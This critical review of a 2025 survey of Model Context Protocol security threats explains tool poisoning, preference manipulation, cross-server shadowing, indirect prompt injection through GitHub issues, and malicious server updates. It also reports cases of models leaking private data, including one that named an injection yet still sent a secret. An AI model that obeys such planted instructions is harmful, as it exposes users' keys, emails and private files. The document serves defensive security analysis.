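# Hou et al.'s 2025 survey of security threats in the Model Context Protocol

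## What the survey covers and which version to read

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and use outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Before then, a developer who wanted an AI application to query a database and post to Slack had to write a separate connection for each, with its own login procedure and error handling. With MCP, a developer writes a small program called a server once, and every application that supports the standard can use it. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

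An MCP server is often a stranger's code, and it works alongside a model that may be able to read the user's files and send the user's email. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a 2025 survey by Xinyi Hou, Yanjie Zhao, Shenao Wang and Haoyu Wang of Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, sorts the security threats by stage in a server's life, from when its developer names it to its later updates. The survey has two very different versions. The revised one, from October 2025, is the better one to read for judging a server, because the first has no entry for tool poisoning, in which a developer hides instructions to the model in a tool's description.

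### One request, step by step

In the survey's example, a user asks for Apple's latest share price to be sent by email. The user types this into the host, which is the AI application, such as a chat program like Claude Desktop or a code editor like Cursor. If the user has connected the host to two servers, one for share prices and one for email, the host contains two clients, components that each keep the connection to one server.

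Each client first requests a list of tools from its server. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The host passes these descriptions to the model together with the user's request. The model picks the share-price tool and writes a call to it, with Apple's ticker symbol as the input. The client passes the call to the server, the server queries a market-data service on the web, and the price comes back by the same route. Once the model has the price, it picks the email tool and drafts the message. The second client passes that call to the second server, which gives the message to a mail provider. The model only produces text, which the programs around it act on, so it never accesses the market-data service or the mailbox directly.

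A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools carry out operations. Resources are data for the model to read, such as a local file or a log of customer interactions. In MCP, a prompt is a ready-made template, such as one that keeps a support chatbot's answers uniform.

Much of the survey concerns risks that arise because a server's developer writes the tool descriptions, which are the model's only way of knowing what a tool is for. A description is free text, so a developer can include instructions that have nothing to do with the tool, and Hou and colleagues point out that models treat these descriptions as authoritative. The model also receives the results of each call, so a web page or bug report that a tool fetches can carry instructions too. One of the principles on the Model Context Protocol's architecture page is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation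 or see into other servers. This principle doesn't limit how a server's text can affect the model once the host has passed it on.

### Where the survey gets the protocol wrong

Both versions of the survey contain the claim that the client "performs sampling to gather data on tool usage and performance". This is a significant mistake. In MCP, sampling is a request from the server to the host for a completion, which is text generated by the host's model, as the protocol's developers explain in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*. It has nothing to do with collecting usage statistics. The original specification (2024) already used the word this way, so a later change in meaning doesn't explain the mistake.

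The difference matters for security because sampling lets a server send its own prompt to the user's model and receive the answer, without paying for a model or holding a key to one. The 2024 specification therefore recommended that a person always be able to refuse such requests. None of the sixteen threats in the revised survey involves sampling, and a reader who relied on the survey's definition would have no reason to look for one that does.

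In a July 2026 release, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) deprecated sampling but promised it would keep working for at least twelve months. The release also removed the opening handshake and the lasting session between client and server, both of which the survey describes as part of how MCP works. Each request now carries everything the server needs to handle it.

Hou et al. also make a smaller mistake about the client. They write that it analyses what the user wants, chooses the tools and talks to "one or more" servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, a client talks to exactly one server, and the host coordinates the model. Neither mistake invalidates the survey's account of particular attacks, but the specification is the better place to learn how the protocol works.

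### The authors and their earlier work

Hou was a doctoral student under Haoyu Wang when their group began studying stores for custom AI apps, such as OpenAI's GPT Store. Most of these apps are chatbots set up for a particular purpose. For *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) collected 786,036 apps from six stores over five months. They found 15,146 with misleading descriptions, 1,366 that collected sensitive personal information against their own privacy policies, and another 616 that could help with malware, phishing and similar abuses.

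In a second study, *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) looked for copycat apps. They built a program that uses 14 techniques to generate variations on the names of the 1,000 most popular apps, then searched for apps with the altered names. Across six platforms, they found 3,509 of these squatting apps and 9,575 cases of cloning, in which an app copies another's function. In the samples they examined, 18.7% of the squatting apps and 4.9% of the clones behaved maliciously, for example by phishing or distributing malware.

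The MCP survey extends this interest to a new kind of store. The first risk in its first version is a server with a name deceptively close to a trusted one, and it gives the example of a fake "mcp-github" beside a genuine "github-mcp". The app-store papers count bad apps among hundreds of thousands, but the survey has no comparable count of bad MCP servers.

### From nine risks to sixteen threats

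Hou and colleagues posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 30 March 2025, four months after MCP's release, and made minor changes in April. They posted a revised version on 7 October 2025, then published the survey in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (DOI 10.1145/3796519). The organisers of FSE 2026, a software engineering conference, also accepted the survey for their journal-first track, where researchers present work that a journal has already accepted. The abstract for that track matches the October version's, so the journal text covers the same set of threats.

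The first version is still online and easy to download by accident. A copy on Hou's own website is the March 2025 text, and its page headings contain a leftover from the layout template, "Conference'17, July 2017". The abstract is the quickest way to tell the versions apart. If it lists three phases in a server's life, the text is the first version.

Those three phases are creation, operation and update, and Hou, Zhao and colleagues gave each of them three activities and each activity one risk:

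- In creation, the risks are name collision (a lookalike server name), installer spoofing (a doctored installation program) and code injection or a backdoor in the server's code.
- In operation, they are tool name conflict (two tools with the same or similar names), slash command overlap (two tools that answer to the same typed command) and sandbox escape (a tool that breaks out of the closed environment meant to contain it).
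- In the update phase, they are privilege persistence (old access rights that outlive an update), the return of vulnerable versions and configuration drift (settings that wander from a safe baseline).

Exactly one risk for each of nine activities is suspiciously tidy. The risks look more like they were chosen to fill in a framework than found by searching for attacks.

The revised version has four phases: creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. It divides these into 16 activities, such as writing the server's metadata (its name, version and description) and declaring its capabilities. It also lists 16 threats, but these no longer correspond one-to-one with the activities. Eight of the nine old risks remain, some under new names (name collision is now "namespace typosquatting"), and slash command overlap has been dropped.

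Eight entries are new or newly separate. Three of them are tool poisoning, credential theft and unauthorised access. Preference manipulation means wording a tool description so that the model favours the tool. The first version mentioned this only in passing, under tool name conflict. In cross-server shadowing, one server interferes with the tools of another. In indirect prompt injection, a tool fetches outside content that contains instructions to the model. Tool chaining abuse combines harmless-looking calls into a harmful sequence. In a rug pull, a server turns malicious after people have come to trust it.

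Five of these eight risks, from tool poisoning to tool chaining abuse, work because a language model reads text and acts on it. Of the risks kept from the first version, only tool name conflict depends on this. The others could affect any collection of downloadable software. The first version is therefore largely a list of familiar software risks applied to MCP, and the October version added most of the risks specific to using a language model.

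Some of the added material reviews attacks on MCP that other groups had published by then. For example, Hou et al. rely on another team's experiments for the strongest form of preference manipulation.

### How the revised version sorts the threats

The revised taxonomy classifies threats by type of attacker and by origin, meaning the stage of the server's life at which the threat enters. The fourth attacker type, security flaws, covers weaknesses that arise through neglect rather than from an attacker.

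| Attacker type | Creation (7) | Deployment (1) | Operation (5) | Maintenance (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious developers (7) | Namespace typosquatting; tool name conflict; preference manipulation; tool poisoning; rug pulls; cross-server shadowing; command injection or backdoor | – | – | – |
| External attackers (2) | – | Installer spoofing | Indirect prompt injection | – |
| Malicious users (4) | – | – | Credential theft; sandbox escape; tool chaining abuse; unauthorised access | – |
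| Security flaws (3) | – | – | – | Vulnerable versions; privilege persistence; configuration drift |

Most of the grid is empty. Each attacker type appears in only one stage, except external attackers, who appear in two.

A threat can originate well before it causes harm. For example, a developer writes a poisoned tool description during creation, but the damage comes during operation, when a model reads it. The survey's first version listed tool name conflict under operation, when the wrong tool gets called, but the revised version moved it to creation, when somebody chooses the name.

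Sorting threats by origin makes sense for prevention because it shows who could have stopped each threat before it reached a user. Hou et al. arrange their recommendations by the same four stages. For the creation stage, for instance, they advise developers to check before release that no capability exceeds its stated limits.

The columns can also mislead readers who take them to show when each threat causes harm. Someone who looks only under operation for what can go wrong while a server is running will find five threats but miss tool poisoning, cross-server shadowing and rug pulls, all of which harm users of a running server.

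### How the authors worked

The survey draws on two kinds of work. The first is a catalogue compiled by hand. In the survey's first version, it describes 22 companies and products that had adopted MCP and lists 15 server directories, which are websites, repositories or applications where people find servers to install. On 27 March 2025 the largest, MCP.so, had 4,774 servers, while Anthropic's official collection had 320. These figures give a fair idea of how much of the supply was outside anyone's official control, but they only count listings and don't show whether a server is safe or whether anybody uses it.

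The second is a set of demonstrations in the revised version. Hou and colleagues wrote small malicious or vulnerable servers and ran them with a host they had built, isolated from real systems. Each demonstration is a proof of concept, showing that an attack is possible under conditions the researchers arranged. The abstract calls them "real-world case studies", which overstates how realistic they are.

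In the survey's demonstration of tool poisoning, a tool that adds two numbers has a hidden instruction in its description to read a key file and send the contents to an outside address. In the printed session, the assistant tries to do both, but the attempt to read the file ends in an error and the sending is only simulated. The caption nevertheless describes sensitive data as leaked. The session supports only the narrower claim that the model followed the hidden instruction, which is still a serious problem.

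Hou et al. did not measure how often any of the attacks succeeds, and they did not compare models. Their demonstrations therefore don't show how often a poisoned description would work against a given host and model. Hou et al. have published their data and example implementations on GitHub, so others can run the same servers against the hosts and models they use.

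## Choosing and installing a server

The server directory MCP.so more than tripled in six months, reaching 16,592 listings in September 2025. Seven of the survey's sixteen threats can already be present when someone installs a server, and they are hard to spot from a directory listing.

### What the directories list

Hou and colleagues checked 300 MCP.so entries and found that 30 had nothing to do with MCP and 18 were unfinished or unavailable. If no entry fell into both groups, 252 of the 300 (84%) were usable in principle. At that rate, the whole directory would contain about 13,900 usable servers. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 13,200 to 14,600.

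A server can be finished and available but still not worth considering, and directory totals are a poor guide to how many are. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found 8,401 valid projects across six markets, but more than half were low-value or abandoned. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six directories in the summer of 2025, but some of the listings pointed to the same code.

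### Lookalike names and hijacked listings

Namespace typosquatting, the survey's term for lookalike server names, can fool a model as well as a person. Hou et al. point out that a model chooses between connected servers by name and description alone. In their demonstration, a model had to commit some code and could use either the genuine "github-mcp" or the fake "mcp-github". It picked the fake, which made the commit and also copied the user's access token. But the fake was described as "fast & easy", so the model may have picked it for that reason rather than because it confused the names.

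Server names are easy to confuse on npm, the main directory of JavaScript packages. Developers add "mcp" or "mcp-server" before or after a product's name, with no standard form. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in these additions, and 80.6% of the groups involved different developers. Most are presumably innocent, since two people can write a server for the same product, but a user can't tell from the name which one the product's own company made.

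The survey recommends signed manifests, which are files that tie a server's name to a verified publisher, and recommends that hosts display the publisher's identity. Without these, it is safest to follow the link to the server from the product's own website.

Even a listing with the right name can lead to the wrong server. Most directories only link to code on GitHub, and when a developer deletes or renames a GitHub account, somebody else can eventually register the old name. Li and Gao found 212 listings whose account names were free to claim, and another 304 that worked only because GitHub redirected visitors from a renamed account. Whoever claims such a name can put a malicious server at the address the directory lists. Li and Gao also found nine GitHub access tokens in setup examples on MCP.so. Five were still valid, and an attacker could have used them to rewrite genuine servers. None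 of the survey's sixteen threats quite covers this kind of takeover, and comparing names wouldn't catch it.

### Malicious code in the installer or the server

Setting up a server by hand means editing a configuration file, so volunteers have written installers that do it with one command. These unofficial installers are popular; mcp-installer, for example, had 767 stars on GitHub in March 2025 and 1,432 by September. In installer spoofing, an attacker exploits this convenience by distributing a doctored installer. Hou et al. don't cite an actual case of this. They recommend that an installer show a package's source, version, signature and destination, ask the user to confirm, and refuse any package whose checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, differs from the published one.

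A genuine installer can still deliver a harmful server. The server may contain a backdoor, which is hidden code that gives an attacker access, or allow command injection, which means getting the server to run input as a command. In the survey's example, which combines the two, a tampered software library makes a file-reading tool run any command that someone appends to the file's path. The tool still returns the file, so the user notices nothing.

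The survey lists this threat under malicious developers, but a careless developer can create the same vulnerability. Li and Gao found a chart-drawing server that passed the model's input straight to a function that executes it as code. Hou et al. mainly recommend signed, reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical program. That would expose a program that someone had altered after reviewers checked the source, but not a flaw in the source itself, because a developer can sign careless code too.

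### Tools that compete for the model's choice

Once a user connects a server, its tools join the list the model chooses from. Two servers may both offer a tool named send_email, and if the model picks the wrong one, a private message could go through an attacker's server. To prevent this tool name conflict, Hou et al. recommend putting the server's name before the tool's name, as in "gmail-mcp.send_email".

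Distinct names only protect users if the host uses them when it calls a tool. Cursor already used such prefixes when Li and Gao tested it. The model picked send_email from the intended server, but Cursor ignored the prefix and ran whichever send_email came first in its list. Cursor's developers classified this as a functional issue.

Preference manipulation means promoting a tool in its description so that a model will choose it over others. Hou and colleagues illustrate it with one exchange in which a model has three tools for adding numbers, and one tool's description calls it the best and most reliable. The model uses that tool to add 5 and 1, then cites the description when the user asks why. This is weak evidence that the description caused the choice, because they report no runs without the claim or with the tools in another order, and a model's explanation of its choice may not give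 the real cause.

In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed one manipulated server among five competitors that did the same job, and gave the model ten requests. They repeated this for eight kinds of server and five models. When the manipulated server's description opened with "This is the best tool in the world", the models chose that server every time in almost all settings.

Because a boast like that is easy to spot, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write subtler advertisements and refine them over several rounds to look less suspicious. The models then chose the manipulated server at very different rates:

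| Model | Requests that went to the manipulated server |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% |
| Qwen3 | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 22% |

They compare these rates with 16.7%, the share each of six servers would get from random choice. They assumed this baseline rather than measuring it, so the GPT-4o result may reflect no effect, but the other four results are too large to dismiss that way.

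The survey advises platforms to audit descriptions for manipulative phrasing, which would at best catch clumsy attackers. When Wang and colleagues had language models judge the descriptions, the models flagged 37.5% of the "best tool" versions, 10% of the unaltered ones and at most 5% of the refined advertisements. More encouragingly, when six of eight competing servers used manipulation, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini all chose one that didn't.

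Newer models seem somewhat harder to persuade. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to AI agents. The attack success rate across its five conditions that relied on a tool's wording averaged 53% for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-5.4. For Claude, the average fell from 26% with 3.5 Sonnet to 18% with Opus 4.6.

### Descriptions that redirect the model

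Tool poisoning goes further than getting a tool chosen, because the tool's description contains instructions for the model to do something the user never asked for. Li and Gao's version shows how this can leak a file without any malicious code. Their tool adds two numbers but has a third input called "sidenote". According to the description, the tool will fail unless this input contains the user's private SSH key, a file that lets its owner log in to other computers. When the user asks for a sum, the model first has the host open the key file with the host's own file-reading tool. It then calls the adding tool with the key as the third input, which sends the key to the server and gives the user the correct sum.

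The survey's own demonstration is weaker. Nothing leaked, and even a successful attack would have revealed no secret, because the target was a public key, which people share so that other computers can recognise them. The assistant also mentioned in its answer that "background steps" had run.

Hou et al. recommend scanning tool descriptions for phrases like "read file" before publication, and having the host remove commands before they reach the model. But honest developers also put commands in descriptions. On MCP.so, Li and Gao found an email-listing tool whose description included an instruction to use a second tool to mark messages as handled. A filter strict enough to stop every attack would probably break tools like this one. Hou et al. also suggest that hosts monitor for unusual sequences of tool calls, such as a calculator followed by a network request. This seems more promising because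 it doesn't depend on the attacker's wording.

Cross-server shadowing also works through a tool's description. Li and Gao gave an adding tool a description claiming that all email should go to the attacker's address. When the user asked to email someone, the model called the genuine email tool with the wrong recipient, even though the adding tool never ran. The attack worked in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call and sometimes displayed a refusal but made the call anyway.

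The survey's remedy for shadowing is to use full tool names and warn the user when two servers offer tools with the same name. This wouldn't stop the attack in the survey's own example, where the hostile text is in a tool called "add", a name no other tool shares. The user could stop that attack by checking the recipient before approving the call, but three of the four hosts that Li and Gao tested hid such details by default and showed only a summary.

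### How often models obey poisoned descriptions

Published success rates for tool poisoning vary widely, even for the same model. In *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), it worked on GPT-4o in 25.1% of runs. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), which ran each of 32 test cases five times, it worked on GPT-4o in 98% to 100% of runs for command execution, code injection and leaks of sensitive information. The two studies used different attacks and tasks, so neither figure predicts results in another setup. Comparisons between models within one study are more useful.

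Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, running 2,000 attacks of 12 types against ten popular models, with real tools instead of simulated ones. The attacks included lookalike tool names, boastful descriptions, poisoned descriptions and fake error messages. The highest attack success rate was 75.83%. They concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions.

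Recent results don't fit that conclusion. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested current models in twelve frameworks for building AI agents. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of test conditions overall, but the rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 conditions and explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. A model can evidently be good at following instructions without following an attacker's.

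However, Claude Sonnet 5 would identify the description as a prompt injection and still send the secret. Li and Gao had seen similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier.

In about two thirds of the successes counted in the 22.9%, the evidence was a call to the attacker's tool, and in another 23% it was contact with the attacker's address. Shaikh and Montaruli verified the theft of a secret in only 12.1% of successes, or roughly 2.8% of all conditions. They found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of the twelve frameworks, so whatever protection users had came mostly from the model.

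### How many listed servers are dangerous

The most quoted figures come from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract describes an evaluation of 1,899 servers, with general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. The 7.2% is a share of the 583 servers left after Hasan and colleagues dropped every project with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, and the 5.5% is not a share of all 1,899 either. A standard code scanner found vulnerabilities in 42 of the 583. Half of the 42 had exposed credentials, such as a developer's own OpenAI key left in the code, which mainly endangers the key's owner. The scanner found nothing in the servers companies maintain for their own products.

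The tool-poisoning figure comes from a much smaller sample. Hasan and colleagues tried a specialised scanner on 83 randomly chosen servers and got it to work on 73. It flagged four of those (5.5%). With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. They call these cases "potential" tool poisoning in the results but omit that qualification in the abstract.

Li and Gao's larger search suggests that real poisoning was much rarer. Their program extracted tools from about 31,000 listed servers and flagged suspicious descriptions in 18 of them, or about one in 1,700. Most of the 18 were demonstrations, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. The program searched for set phrases and attention-grabbing labels, so it would have missed subtler attacks, but its result is still hard to reconcile with a rate of one server in 18.

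A user who picks a server from a directory is much more likely to get one with ordinary flaws than a malicious one. The same program found exploitable code in 833 servers, or 2.7%, though four of the 41 checked by hand were false alarms. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry in August 2026 and found high-severity problems in 11.14%, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. The most common problem was accepting network connections without checking who was connecting.

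### Which recommendations a user can apply

The survey's advice for the creation and deployment phases is sensible, but most of it is for developers.

| Recommendation | Who must act | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the name, version and a fingerprint of the code automatically, and check them before release | Developer; a directory could repeat the check | Compare the fingerprint with the download, if the developer publishes one |
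| Check that each capability stays within its declared limits | Developer | Read the tool list and turn down needless permissions |
| Keep capabilities in separate modules that check their inputs | Developer | Little, short of reading the code |
| Build reproducibly and sign the package | Developer; a directory could require it | Verify the signature or checksum |
| Run the server in a sandbox | User, or the host's developer | Limit its files, network access and accounts |

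The sandbox is the most useful of these because it doesn't require trust in the developer. Hou and colleagues suggest limiting a file server to a single folder and giving a database server a read-only account. Some servers require far more access than they need. While setting up servers by hand, Hasan and colleagues found one for Apple Notes that required access to the entire disk. Their specialised scanner hadn't flagged this.

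But sandboxing a server doesn't protect against a poisoned tool description. In Li and Gao's attack, the private key was read by the host's own tool, and the host would have been outside any sandbox around the server. The hosts they tested asked for confirmation before each tool call by default, but also offered an automatic mode that skipped this step. Someone trying an unfamiliar server should leave that mode off, expand the details of each call, and disconnect any server that can reach email or private files.

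## Running and updating a server

Checking a server before installation isn't enough, because the server will later fetch text that strangers wrote, and its developer can change the code at any time. Nine of the survey's sixteen threats arise mainly after installation.

### Instructions in fetched content

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in data that the server retrieves, without tampering with the server itself. In Hou and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to list the issues in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report. One issue, titled "About the Author", contains an instruction to open a private repository and include its files. The server returns the issue as data, but the model reads it alongside the user's request and follows the instruction. It calls the same tool on the private repository, and the server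 returns a confidential plan.

This demonstration doesn't leak anything to an attacker. The plan appears only in the user's own session, and the server's single tool can read issues but can't post anything. The printed code also doesn't log in to GitHub, so it couldn't access a real private repository.

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, had already given a more complete demonstration. The company's researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories, and placed a malicious issue in the public one. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop with GitHub's official server, to look at the open issues. Claude read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read the names of the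 user's private projects, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

GitHub's server worked as its developers intended, so fixing its code wouldn't have removed the problem. An attentive user who had left confirmation on for each call could have stopped the attack when the agent tried to access the private repository. But as Invariant Labs point out, many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. The researchers give no success rate, and newer models may resist this attack better, as some do with poisoned tool descriptions.

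In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning its server's calls involving public repositories for passwords and access tokens. This blocks one serious kind of leak, but it probably wouldn't have caught what Claude published, because a salary or a plan to move house doesn't look like a password.

Hou et al. advise treating all tool results as potentially hostile and neutralising any instructions in them. They don't explain how software would recognise these instructions, which could be difficult because ordinary bug reports are also full of commands.

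### Harmful chains of permitted calls

The user's account allowed every call in the Invariant attack. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison attributes the danger to combining access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. A permission check on a single call can't detect this combination, because posting to a public repository is normally harmless and the check has no record that the text came from a private one.

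The survey lists this threat as tool chaining abuse. One of its main recommendations for the operation phase, a filter that compares each request with the server's declared capabilities, has the same weakness. The filter would reject an attempt to delete a file with a read-only tool, the example Hou and colleagues give, but it would allow every step of the GitHub attack.

Their advice on chaining itself is better. They suggest requiring the user's approval for chains, restricting which tools can receive another tool's output, and flagging sequences such as reading a local file and then contacting an outside address. Invariant Labs propose a rule of this kind for GitHub that would limit the assistant to one repository per session. It would have stopped their attack at the first private repository, but it would also block users who have a good reason to work on two repositories in one session.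 Because it covers only GitHub actions, it wouldn't prevent private text from being sent by email.

Hou et al. describe tool chaining abuse as something a model does without the user intending it, but their demonstration doesn't show this. In the printed session, the user asks the assistant to read a settings file, query a database using the password in that file and save the results to a public folder, and the assistant only follows those instructions. This could matter if a malicious user had access to a company's shared assistant, but Invariant's attack is much better evidence that a model will carry out a harmful chain of tool calls its user never requested.

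### Keys left in readable files

A server that works with someone's accounts needs credentials, and users often supply them by pasting an API key, a kind of password for programs, into a configuration file. Hou and colleagues list where Claude Desktop, Cursor and other hosts keep these files. The locations are predictable and the keys are in plain text, so an attacker who gets into the computer can easily find and read them.

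The security firm Trail of Bits found in tests that every account on a Mac could read Claude Desktop's configuration file (*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, 2025). Cursor and Windsurf stored conversation logs with the same permissions, which exposed any key a user had typed into the chat. A volunteer-made server for the design program Figma saved the user's access token in a file that other accounts could read and, with some system settings, change. An attacker who could change the file could replace the token with one for the attacker's own account, and the victim would unknowingly save confidential designs there.

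Trail of Bits collected these examples in spring 2025 and didn't measure how common the problem was. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, the security company Trend Micro examined the code of 19,402 servers and found that the developers of 48% of them recommended putting secrets in a ".env" file, another plain-text settings file. That shows how common this risky advice is, but not how many keys thieves could reach.

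Stricter file permissions stop other accounts from reading stored keys, but a local MCP server usually runs under the user's own account. A malicious server could therefore read the keys meant for all the other servers. Servers are safer if they store keys in the operating system's encrypted keychain or use OAuth, a login standard that can give a server a short-lived token with limited rights. If a server supports neither, the user can at least create a key with the narrowest rights the service offers.

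The survey's table lists credential theft as originating in the operation phase, but the text describes a weakness that arises when the user sets up the server. Anyone using the table as a checklist should look for this threat at deployment.

### Servers that outsiders can reach

Hou and colleagues use the term "sandbox escape" more loosely in the revised version than in the first. They rightly point out that MCP provides no isolation of its own, so a server can do whatever its environment allows. But in their example, a Chrome extension sends commands to a local server that requires no login. The main fault is the missing login, so the case is hard to distinguish from their next threat, unauthorised access.

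Hou et al. recommend keeping the sandbox active during every request, so that a server's attempt to read outside the permitted folder fails and triggers an alert. The sandbox doesn't control what the server does with the data it needs for its job.

In the survey's demonstration of unauthorised access, a server runs operating-system commands for anyone who presents a valid session identifier, and it issues an identifier to anyone who opens its address. Hou et al. warn that an attacker could reuse a leaked identifier, but an attacker can get one directly from the server. The short-lived sessions they recommend limit the damage from a stolen identifier but can't replace a login.

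The demonstration also connects to servers over the web using a method that the protocol's maintainers have deprecated. In Kraishan's registry scan, 308 servers still declared this method, and 44% of them had at least one high-severity finding, compared with 12% of servers using its replacement.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went beyond scanning code and tested running servers. Padilla, an independent researcher, searched eleven sources for servers on the public internet, confirmed 640 over four scans in July 2026, and ran automated tests on 414 of them. The most prominent result is that 91.8% lacked OAuth. Padilla later calls these servers "unauthenticated", but a server without OAuth may still require a key or a fixed token. The tests also excluded servers that demanded credentials at first contact, which skewed the sample.

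A better figure is 23%, from the only scan that counted servers whose tools anyone could use without credentials. It found 106 of them among 464 confirmed servers. Even this may be too high for internet-facing servers in general, since the scan wouldn't have confirmed a server that refused the first contact.

The individual flaws are more convincing than the percentages. Padilla filed 68 vulnerability reports after checking each by hand, and 19 were public when the study appeared in August. One document-search server inserted the user's search text directly into a database query, so an outsider could rewrite the query. Another fetched any web address it was given, including an internal one that can supply credentials for Amazon's cloud. The developers fixed both flaws.

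Many of the servers were probably short-lived experiments, since 193 of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July were gone three days later. The results also don't apply to servers that run only on the user's computer, because outsiders can't reach those over the internet.

### Updates that turn a server malicious

Hou and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a news server called "hotnews". On its first run, it returns real headlines about a company. On its second, it leaves out bad news and adds promotion. They write that the maintainer "pushes a subtle update" between the two runs, but their code contains no update. The program includes the harmful part from the start and leaves a marker on the computer during its first run so that it behaves differently on the next.

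One of the survey's recommended defences is version pinning, which means staying on one exact version until the user decides to change it. Pinning the hotnews server would keep its malicious code in place, and a valid signature would only confirm that the user had the developer's real program. To catch the malicious code, someone would have to read it or monitor what the server does over several runs. Pinning does protect against a later harmful update if the user already has a clean version.

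One example is postmark-mcp, a server for sending email through the company Postmark. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that fifteen versions of the package had worked normally, but the sixteenth, 1.0.16, contained one extra line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, which used its name and, according to Koi, code copied from its genuine server.

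According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. This short gap suggests that the case was at least as much an impersonation as a rug pull, although Koi present it as a respected tool going bad. A user who had looked for the server through Postmark's own website could have avoided the package.

The number of stolen emails is uncertain too. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 a day assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi call this a guess. The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total.

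Several of the survey's other defences would probably have failed here. The server added the hidden recipient after the model had made its call, so a user who expanded the call's details would have seen nothing wrong. A sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark wouldn't have helped if the copies went out through Postmark with the original emails. Waiting before updating would have worked better, because a public malware database listed the package on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

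Official packages can also turn malicious. In November 2025 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected the MCP server package of Postman, a software company unrelated to Postmark. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) describes the package's malicious code as stealing tokens. The survey lists rug pulls under malicious developers, but here the developer was a victim. Finding the package through Postman's own website wouldn't have protected anyone.

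### How often published servers change

Kraishan's census covered 8,900 servers in the official registry that had published more than one version by August 2026. Across 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions, Kraishan compared the descriptions, software packages and web addresses. At least one of these changed in 51.1% of the servers, and 40.6% made what Kraishan calls a silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed.

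The 40.6% figure overstates the problem because it counts any rewritten description as a silent change, even a corrected typo, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. The more worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their registry name while their web address moved to a different site. Kraishan believes most of these were routine moves, but the protocol doesn't notify users of them, so a user couldn't tell a routine move from a takeover.

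The census also wouldn't show the most important kind of change, in which a developer replaces a harmless tool description with a poisoned one, because the registry doesn't store tool descriptions.

In Kraishan's code scan, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code, and elsewhere in the study larger programs had more findings. Frequent changes are a reason to look at a server more closely, but not a good reason to reject it.

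### Outdated versions

Refusing every update would leave a server with flaws that its developer has already fixed. Hou and colleagues argue that unofficial installers make this more likely by delivering old versions. As evidence, they compare the installers' popularity with the number of servers they offer:

| Installer | GitHub stars, March 2025 | GitHub stars, September 2025 | Servers, March 2025 | Servers, September 2025 |
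|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery CLI | 170 | 407 | 2,942 | 7,437 |
| mcp.run | – | – | 118 | 242 |
| mcp-get | 318 | 483 | 59 | 59 |
| Toolbase | – | – | 24 | 24 |
| mcp-installer | 767 | 1,432 | – | – |

Hou et al. conclude that popularity is rising while the supply of maintained servers, apart from Smithery's, stays largely the same. Only mcp-get clearly fits this pattern. The number of servers at mcp.run more than doubled, and the other two installers each lack one of the figures needed to check this.

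It is plausible that installers deliver outdated versions, but these star and server counts are not evidence that they do, and even a perfect fit would prove little. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it, and the number of servers on a list doesn't show how old their versions are. All 59 servers at mcp-get could have been updated the day before they were counted. A proper test would compare the version each installer delivers with the newest one available.

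Hou et al. recommend automatic server updates that authenticate each package, check that it is compatible, and restore the last stable version if something fails. Authentication protects against packages from unknown publishers, but not against a malicious update from the usual publisher, as happened with postmark-mcp. Restoring an earlier version can also bring back an old vulnerability. A reasonable compromise is to pin versions, wait a week or two before routine updates, and install security fixes promptly.

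### Old access rights and altered settings

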